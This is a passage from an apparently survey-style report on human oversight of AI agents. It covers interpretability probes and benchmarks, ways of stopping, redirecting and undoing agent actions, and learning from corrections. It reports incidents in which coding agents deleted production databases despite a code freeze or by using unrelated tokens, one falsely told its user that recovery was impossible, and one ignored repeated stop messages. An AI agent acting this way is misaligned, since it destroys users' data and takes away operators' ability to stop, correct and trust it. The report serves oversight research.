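In the check closest to diagnosis, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and the NLA descriptions had to show whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. jaisood likewise concludes that an influence can appear in an NLA's description without any indication of whether it changed the outcome. Diagnosis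 requires knowing whether it did, so an NLA can suggest which cause to test by replay but can't replace the test.

NLAs are improving. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by penalising false claims briefly at the end of training. Penalising them throughout training made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

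### Pando and the value of an internal reading

An internal reading may be accurate and still add nothing to what an investigator could learn by questioning the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues published a benchmark in *Pando* (April 2026) to measure what internal readings add. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, each using its own hidden rule based on one to four of ten fields. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third learned no explanation.

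One set of models decided whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, price and other details. Suppose a model's rule is to buy used cars under $50,000 and new cars at $50,000 or more. This rule is invented, but the real ones were random, so they didn't have to make sense either. The model is given a new BMW with leather seats and 300 horsepower for $70,000, and answers yes.

| Type of explanation | What the model adds |
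|---|---|
| Faithful | Because the car is new and costs at least $50,000 |
| Absent | Nothing useful |
| Misleading | Because the seats are leather and it has over 250 horsepower |

The investigator sees the model's answers for ten cars and has to predict its answers for 90 others. An investigator who believes the misleading explanation will be right about half the time, because the rule doesn't use seats or horsepower. Attribution scores each field by its influence on the answer, so condition and price should score highest. But the investigator can't read the price threshold from the scores. If the investigator puts it at $60,000, the predictions will be wrong for every car priced between $50,000 and $60,000, which is about one car in ten when prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000.

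Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an internal reading can improve the accuracy of an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here, I is the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the reading adds about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case already provide. If the explanation already gives the complete rule, I is zero and the reading can't help. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

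The proof starts with an ideal investigator who gives "yes" a probability p and so is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. A reading can improve this only by changing p, so the average gain can't exceed the average change in p, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(I/2). An investigator who can't interpret the reading may gain nothing. If a real investigator overlooks something in the examples, a reading can help without adding information.

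These are the average accuracies, each with a margin of about two points either way:

| Evidence, in addition to the ten examples | Absent explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined form of attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
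| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps links between features | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were faithful, asking it worked at least as well as any method of inspecting its internals. When explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient methods added roughly three to five points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and several other methods gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that RelP's scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, while many other methods' scores mostly reflected which field it was. For instance, those methods detected that the model had read the car's colour whether or not colour affected the decision.

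RelP helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions, probably because investigators still had to guess the thresholds. Some of its gain may also have been possible without looking inside the model. A conventional program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 78.5% in the misleading case, almost as much as RelP. The program had an advantage because its search was limited to the correct type of rule, which nobody would know for a real system.

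All the main investigators were language models. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from the evidence and GPT-4.1 applied it, so the results can't show how well a person would use the same scores. The models under study were small, their rules were artificial, and the benchmark did not include NLAs.

### Reading a tool decision before the agent acts

A warning would help an operator most if it came before an action. To provide such a warning, Tatsat and Shater trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, in *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2026). One probe estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and the other estimates whether the tool action would be low, medium or high risk. A monitor could use these estimates to pause an agent that is about to answer without a tool it needs, or to ask for approval before a risky action.

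The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. For GPT-OSS, it flagged 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a needed tool about a third of the time, and the probe flagged roughly three-quarters of these omissions.

The risk probe's 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS is only slightly better than the 88.8% that a rule always answering "low" would have achieved, because most actions were low risk. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and classed 17 of the other 20 as low risk. A security team might accept this performance only if it had other safeguards in place.

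Tatsat and Shater also deleted the most important features and found that the probe's output often changed for GPT-OSS, though rarely for Gemma. This shows what the probe relies on, but not whether the same features control the agent's choice. Testing that would require changing the features while the agent runs. The alert thresholds need resetting for new kinds of task. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test than probes on sparse autoencoder features, but the researchers preferred the features because an auditor can inspect them.

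### What an operator's display would need

Speed is the most obvious obstacle for NLAs. They write about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider them impractical for reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging helped reveal made-up results, which affected a whole stretch of text, but it hid secret words, which showed up mainly at one position. Probes need much less computation, so it might be sensible to run them at every step and use an NLA only to investigate the steps the probes flag.

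Operators also need error rates for their own tasks, because a detector with a seemingly low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes up one in every 1,000 results it reports, and a detector catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of genuine results. The detector will raise about ten false alarms for each real one, so an operator who keeps finding nothing has good reason to ignore later alarms.

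The reading must also help a non-specialist decide what to do. Some of the features behind the tool probes had labels such as "legal and formal language" and "numbers and numerical data", which might help a developer but wouldn't help an accountant decide whether to stop a payment. NLA descriptions are easier to read, but this makes their false details easier to believe. Sometimes a simpler check is enough. For the rigged sum, software could compare the tool's output with the reported answer and display both numbers. The user would then know about the conflict without access to the model's internals, and a developer could use the NLA to find out why it happened.

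None of these studies tested whether internal readings help human operators. Researchers read NLA descriptions during Anthropic's audits, but they were specialists with time to confirm what they found. The benchmarks used language models as investigators. A useful experiment would show operators the same trace with and without an internal reading, include some wrong readings, and measure how many of the agent's errors the operators catch, as well as their speed and confidence.

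## Intervention: stopping, redirecting and undoing

A warning that an agent is about to make a mistake is useful only if the operator can act on it. An operator intervenes by stopping, redirecting, replacing or undoing something the system does. Many interfaces allow only one or two of these.

### Six kinds of intervention

Suppose an agent is emailing 500 invoices, and its operator notices after the first 120 that the price is wrong.

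| Act | What the operator does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the system so that it can resume from the same point | The agent waits before invoice 121 |
| Stop | Ends the run | The other 380 customers get no invoice |
| Veto | Refuses an action before it happens | Too late for the first 120, but the operator can reject invoice 121 |
| Redirect | Changes the goal, plan or limits while the system keeps working | The agent sends the other 380 with the right price |
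| Take over | Does the work in the system's place | The operator sends the other 380 |
| Undo | Reverses the effects of something already done | Impossible for the 120 emails, though the operator can send corrections |

Someone who can intervene in a system in one way can't necessarily intervene in others. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff advise its driverless taxis but don't drive them, so they can redirect a car but can't take it over.

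In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. This was wrong, and he recovered the data, but he could have lost it if he had believed the agent. Operators therefore need a way to check, independently of the agent, which actions they can undo.

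### The timing condition

An intervention can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible,

counting from the first visible sign of trouble. The diagnosis needn't be complete. An operator who can safely pause the system only has to suspect that something is wrong, and can look for the cause afterwards. The Remote Agent team had most of a day because their probe was in no immediate danger.

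On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, so PocketOS had only seconds to stop it. The company lost real bookings held in the database, along with the backups in the same volume.

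According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time, though his own post doesn't mention this. Even if he was, nobody could have noticed the request, understood it and acted in time. It identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so anyone reading it would have had to look up what it referred to. Stopping the agent after Railway had received the request would not have cancelled the deletion. Three other measures could have helped.

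One is a check before the action, so that the deletion waits for a person's approval and the person doesn't have to race to stop it. But the check would have had to show the person that the volume held production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may not be faithful, but if it is, an approval request in the agent's own words would have repeated the mistake.

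Another is a limit on permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, some of them limited to a single environment, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which to pick. A token limited to staging should have blocked the request. The interface for creating tokens, which Crane used before the agent ran, may have been the most important one in this case.

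The third is to make the action reversible. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, so 48 hours would have been enough. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

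Railway eventually recovered the data, so even this deletion could be undone. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. By then, rental firms had already spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

When harm builds up gradually, the delay before an operator stops the system determines how much is lost. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, an operator who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of them.

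### What 695 reported incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 cases in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, searched for agents, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 255 that did not fit. They use "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants.

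Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team arrived at 12 failure modes, and an incident can belong to several. To test the categories, the two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the five modes below, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.91.

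They also coded how much autonomy the agent had when it failed. In 453 incidents (65.2%) autonomy was low, meaning that the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242 (34.8%) it was high, meaning that the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. Five of the modes concern seeing, stopping or undoing what an agent does:

| Failure mode | What it means | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
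|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| No timely intervention | Users can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
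| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo the action, correct it or get redress | 22 | 20 | 42 |

The Replit freeze is an example of insufficient control, and the PocketOS deletion is an example of a lack of timely intervention. Visibility was limited when someone asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop. They couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

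The most common of the 12 modes, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what its user had asked. A journalist told OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A setting that let it search but not pay would have prevented the purchase without ending the search. Wang and colleagues find that users mostly lack such intermediate controls. For example, the design company Figma disabled its whole AI tool after finding that it kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

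These counts describe reported incidents, not how often each failure happens. Press reports probably favour severe outcomes and consumer products. They rarely cover cases where an operator stops an agent in time, so the collection can't show how often interventions succeed. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from other changes in the technology. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that qualified, none of which required a new category. This suggests that the search missed about 230 cases in all.

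All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as the underlying model. Incident reports can't test this directly, because nobody reran the same task with different settings. But Railway's two deletion policies illustrate it, since a deletion was reversible through one channel and took effect immediately through the other.

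### Stop commands that the agent has to obey

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

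Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended the process. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

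Yue noticed the problem early and understood it well enough to know that the agent had to stop. The delay came in the last part of the timing condition, the time to act, because the messages she sent from her phone didn't stop the agent. It is unclear whether they waited in a queue or the model processed them and continued. Either way, a stop sent as a message works only if the agent receives it and acts on it. Ending the process doesn't require the agent to respond, but Yue could do that only at the computer.

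The code freeze at Replit had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions but cannot cross a real boundary. Replit's response to the deletion included such a boundary, the automatic separation of development and live databases. The company also announced work on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their live code.

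Boundaries can also fail. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to prevent the agent from making changes until the user approves.

That same month, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro got past a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It had inherited the elevated access of the engineer who gave it the task. According to Wang and colleagues, it then decided to delete and recreate an environment, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A limit that depends on who is making a change therefore has to treat the agent separately from the person it works for.

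### What an undo needs

An undo works only if enough of the earlier state survives to restore it. In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity was clearing a project's cache, a folder of temporary files, for a user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that Antigravity ran a deletion command on the whole D: drive instead of the folder. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) explains that the command bypassed the recycle bin, and the user reported that attempts to recover the files had largely failed.

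The recycle bin and Railway's 48-hour window both protected people who deleted things by clicking, but neither covered deletions made through commands and APIs, which agents usually use. To make agents' actions reversible, designers need to build undo into the underlying system rather than into the screens that people use.

Even then, it may cover only some actions. Another Railway customer, who had accidentally deleted part of a database, asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS got. A reply in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called the two cases "very different", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An operator who had heard only that Railway's deletions were reversible could easily have missed the distinction.

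Some actions affect other people in ways that no backup can undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. The user asked the agent to reverse this, but it replied that it could not put the member back in the same position. That member had never dealt with the agent and had no interface through which to object.

### When stopping is unsafe

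A reliable stop control, like the one for Remote Agent, is still valuable because it requires little diagnosis and can work on failures that nobody foresaw.

But stopping a system is safe only if it can safely stay in its current state. If someone had stopped Kiro after it deleted the environment but before it recreated it, the service would have stayed offline until somebody finished the job. Software engineers often avoid this problem by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is harder when an agent acts on the physical world. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not undo the visits it had already caused.

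A moving car can't simply switch itself off either. Several companies design their driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if a car can't contact remote staff in time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without help.

A stopped car may also be in the way, and a person then has to take over and move it. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* quotes a letter in which the company explains that this lets them promptly move a vehicle "that may be in a compromising position".

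### Taking over a vehicle

Someone who takes over has to know what is happening, which the captain of the 747 did not. This is difficult for a person who has been doing something else. Saghafian and colleagues cite a time of about 27 seconds for returning from another task, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 750 metres.

Warnings don't necessarily make a driver ready to take over. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. He had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, the system was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Hands on the wheel are an imperfect measure of attention, but he was probably not prepared to take over at short notice.

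Waymo's remote assistance doesn't require such a fast takeover. On 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it needs information, and its software can use or reject the advice. The car therefore keeps control of its moment-to-moment driving, and the person helps with slower decisions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

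Much of the political argument has been about network delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, or 7 metres during a round trip. The companies that gave Markey's office an average reported one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

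A person probably needs much longer than either delay to understand the scene. Particle News, summarising Waymo's letter to the senator, reports that the cars resolve most of their requests before a human responds. That is reassuring if the cars resolve them correctly, but it also suggests that remote staff often answer too late to affect what the car does.

All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether Waymo's one assistant for every 43 cars is enough. If all 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road and each request took an assistant one minute, 1.4 requests per car per hour would keep all 70 assistants constantly busy, and cars would have to wait whenever requests came in faster. An event that made many cars request help at once, such as a power cut that put out a city's traffic lights,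 could cause a queue even if requests were normally rare.

A remote assistant's prompt answer can also be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This one incident doesn't show how often cars follow bad advice. But if the car requested help because its software couldn't determine whether to pass, it would have been safer to keep waiting.

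## Corrections that the system learns from

If an operator vetoes an invoice with the wrong price, that invoice doesn't go out, but the agent may put the same price on the next one. A learned correction also changes how the system chooses later actions, so the operator shouldn't have to repeat it.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. Many arms give way when someone pushes them and return to their planned path when the person lets go, so the person would have to hold the arm down for the whole trip. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong, and have the robot plan the rest of the trip with a revised objective.

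Learning from corrections saves the operator work, but it makes misreading a correction more serious. A robot that misreads a push and then forgets it makes one bad movement. If it learns from the push, the mistake can affect everything it does afterwards, and the operator can't see the change directly.

### What a push tells the robot

Someone who pushes down on a robot arm carrying a mug may want the arm to hold the mug lower, move it more slowly or keep it further from a laptop. The push gives the robot a direction and a force, but not the person's reason for pushing.

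The method of Bajcsy and colleagues starts from a list of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as its height above the table. The robot multiplies each feature's total along the path by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the path with the highest score. When someone pushes the arm, the software:

1. bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path the person wanted;
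2. totals the features along both paths;
3. shifts each weight in proportion to the difference;
4. plans a new path with the new weights.

The third step is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. The rule follows from assuming that people's pushes tend to improve the path by their own standards.

Suppose the features are height and distance from the person, with weights of 0 and 1, so the robot ignores height and tries to stay far from the person. The person pushes the mug down, which also brings it slightly closer to them. If the push lowers the total for height from 6 to 3 and the total for distance from 5 to 4, and α = 0.2, then the weight on height becomes 0 + 0.2 × (3 − 6) = −0.6, and the weight on distance becomes 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 5) = 0.8.

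| | Height | Distance | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Corrected path | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |

The robot now favors the lower path, as the person wanted. But it also gives less weight to keeping its distance, which the person may not have wanted, and reversing that will take another push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tested a version that updates only one feature's weight per push. This version protected weights that were already right but hindered the correction of wrong ones.

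Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected an arm as it carried a cup. Participants pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned, and the cup's path was closer to the target. Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, but they found its reactions no easier to anticipate. The test was also fairly easy, because the robot considered only two features in each task, its speed and the feature that needed correcting.

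### Adding words to the push

People can reduce the ambiguity by saying what they mean. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a language model to work out which features a remark refers to, how much their weights should change, and how confident it is. For each feature,

change in weight = (σ²Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

Here Δ is the feature difference caused by the push, μ is the change the language model suggests, σ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion, and Λ is how firmly the rule holds the weight in place. The change is close to μ when the suggestion is very certain, and close to Δ/Λ, based on the push alone, when it is very uncertain. Features the remark doesn't concern get a high Λ.

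Suppose the person in the example says "lower" while pushing, and the language model identifies the feature but not the amount. With Λ = 5 for height and 500 for distance, the weight on height still changes by −3/5 = −0.6, but the weight on distance changes by only −1/500 = −0.002.

In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught a car more accurately with this method than with steering corrections alone or a version that updated from language alone. Their remarks often didn't match the car's features. For example, "Move to the right lane" leaves unclear whether the driver is worried about traffic cones or puddles. Participants preferred the combined method, but didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. An overseer needs to be able to both improve a machine's behaviour and predict it, but in both studies people got better behaviour without feeling better able to predict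 it.

### Corrections the robot has no feature for

Sometimes none of the robot's features match what the person wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from people. The push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Considering several possible sets of weights for its features doesn't solve this, because they are all wrong.

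Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot measured. Someone who wants the arm lower will normally push it down. If the push was mostly sideways and lowered the arm only a little, the person probably wanted something else. The estimate is

β = k / [2 × (E − E*)],

where E is the squared size of the person's push, E* is the smallest value that would have changed the features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, taken here as seven for an arm with seven joints. A downward push with E = 10 and E* = 9 gives β = 3.5. A sideways push with E = 25 and E* = 1 gives about 0.15. The software converts β into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, and takes a smaller step when that probability is low.

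Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot with and without this safeguard. When the correction concerned something the robot didn't represent, the safeguard significantly reduced errors, and participants reported less unintended learning. It made no significant difference when the robot did represent the relevant feature.

The robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted, as the follow-up *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) acknowledges. The person has to keep pushing, and may push harder if they get no message that the robot has discounted the correction. Because the test measures how efficient a push is, not whether it is correct, the robot could also discount a clumsy push from someone who is right and accept a precise one from someone who is mistaken.

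### Letting users edit the reasons

A system that shows its reasons can let users correct them directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program the researchers built to sort messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It shows which words led to each decision and how much each word counts. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance, and undo any change.

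The classifier estimates how likely each word is in each folder. It gives every word a starting count of one, so that no probability is zero, and then adds the number of times the word appears in the folder. The user changes a starting count by dragging a bar. Suppose the program tracks ten words, each folder contains 40 occurrences of them, and "stanley" appears three times in hockey and once in baseball. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 40) = 8% for hockey and (1 + 1)/50 = 4% for baseball, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the user raises the starting count for "stanley" in hockey from one to seven, the hockey probability becomes (7 + 3)/(16 + 40), or about 18%, and the ratio rises to about 4.5 to 1. The explanation is faithful because the classifier calculates with the same numbers that the user edits.

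Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. They measured accuracy as F1, which combines the share of the program's choices that were right with the share of relevant messages it found. A perfect score is 1.

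| | Explanations and editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1, using the program's selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Editing reasons was more efficient, but labelling produced the best classifier when the software could use every word, because the labelling group had provided almost four times as many examples. The clearer benefit for oversight is that people who edited reasons understood the classifier better. But few grasped that the number of messages in each folder also affected its decisions, although the explanation included this. The approach also requires a model simple enough to show in full, which a language model is not.

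### Takeovers as training data

Operators also produce training data whenever they take over. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) train a system on both the moments when an expert steps in and the moments when the expert leaves it alone. Their driving system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

The weakness is that the absence of a correction counts as approval. It is good evidence of acceptable behaviour only if the operator was watching, could recognise a problem and had time to act. If a system makes 100 mistakes and its operator corrects 60, the other 40 go into the training data as acceptable behaviour.

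Takeovers are also ambiguous. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers happened because drivers wanted the car to behave differently, not because the situation required them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording the purpose of each intervention, since pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish a task.

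Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from cars on Chinese roads. Drivers often intervened late or needlessly, so a model that copies them can learn to react late or to avoid reasonable manoeuvres. The researchers generated alternatives by moving the driver's correction earlier in steps of half a second and by varying the model's own plans. A second model scored the alternatives, and one replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if it scored clearly higher. In simulations reconstructed from real drives, the original model succeeded 70.87% of the time, a model that copied the drivers 75.30%, and a model trained with the new method 81.60%. The method still treats uninterrupted driving as a good example, so it helps with late and needless takeovers but not with cases where the driver should have taken over and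 didn't.

### Telling a robot what it did wrong

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examined failures of two robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In 22% to 23% of the instructions the robot failed to carry out, it reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. In the rest, it misunderstood the task, picked the wrong object or abandoned a plan halfway.

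To correct the misjudged movements, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". Software then slightly adjusts the robot's movements during that time. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, these corrections raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. Success on two tasks that needed several steps stayed at 0 of 30.

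Here the software replays the correction without learning from it, and replaying it can do harm when the original problem is absent. In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, applying one correction to all 50 attempts fixed 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retains corrections. A language model writes the robot's program, and when a person says something like "grasp the cup from the top", the system turns the correction into a written rule that it consults for later tasks. Six participants first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then had it stand a box upright on a shelf. With the rules from the first task, the robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 without them. The two tasks were similar, so the result doesn't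 show how well such rules transfer to less similar tasks.

A correct instruction can also come too late. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot that had already started on the wrong task completed the corrected one in only 7% of attempts. When it first retraced its movements, it succeeded in 91%.

### Corrections in an AI agent's memory

AI agents that remember corrections usually store them as text too. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes their memory as often little more than indexed text files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that some keep nothing from one session to the next. The language model doesn't change, so a stored correction works only if the agent retrieves and follows it.

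Agents often don't learn from corrections. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and tested whether six models respected them in 19 new tasks containing 29 preferences to check.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules | 54.0% |
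| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks on its work | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, so an agent's acknowledgement of a correction is weak evidence that it will comply. TellOnce, the researchers' own system, turns corrections into rules with a stated scope and, where possible, a check that can block an action or prompt a revision. In tests with simulated users, it reduced violations with little effect on task performance. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of preferences with TellOnce and all of them without any memory.

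Following stored notes more reliably isn't always an improvement, because the notes may be wrong. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users make dubious claims in one chat, then asked the agent related questions in a new one. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right. The agent saved this as the user's preference, and later told the user's client to catalogue every item instead of decluttering.

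Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs in which it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already find convincing, so the saved note may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs with no saved note. Newer models failed less often, but their failure rate still more than doubled with a saved note. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had.

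Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, so users need to be able to see and change what an agent has stored, and to undo changes. EluciDebug's users could undo every change they made. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that coding agents work on files with a full version history but don't use version history for their own memory.

### Whether more correction means better alignment

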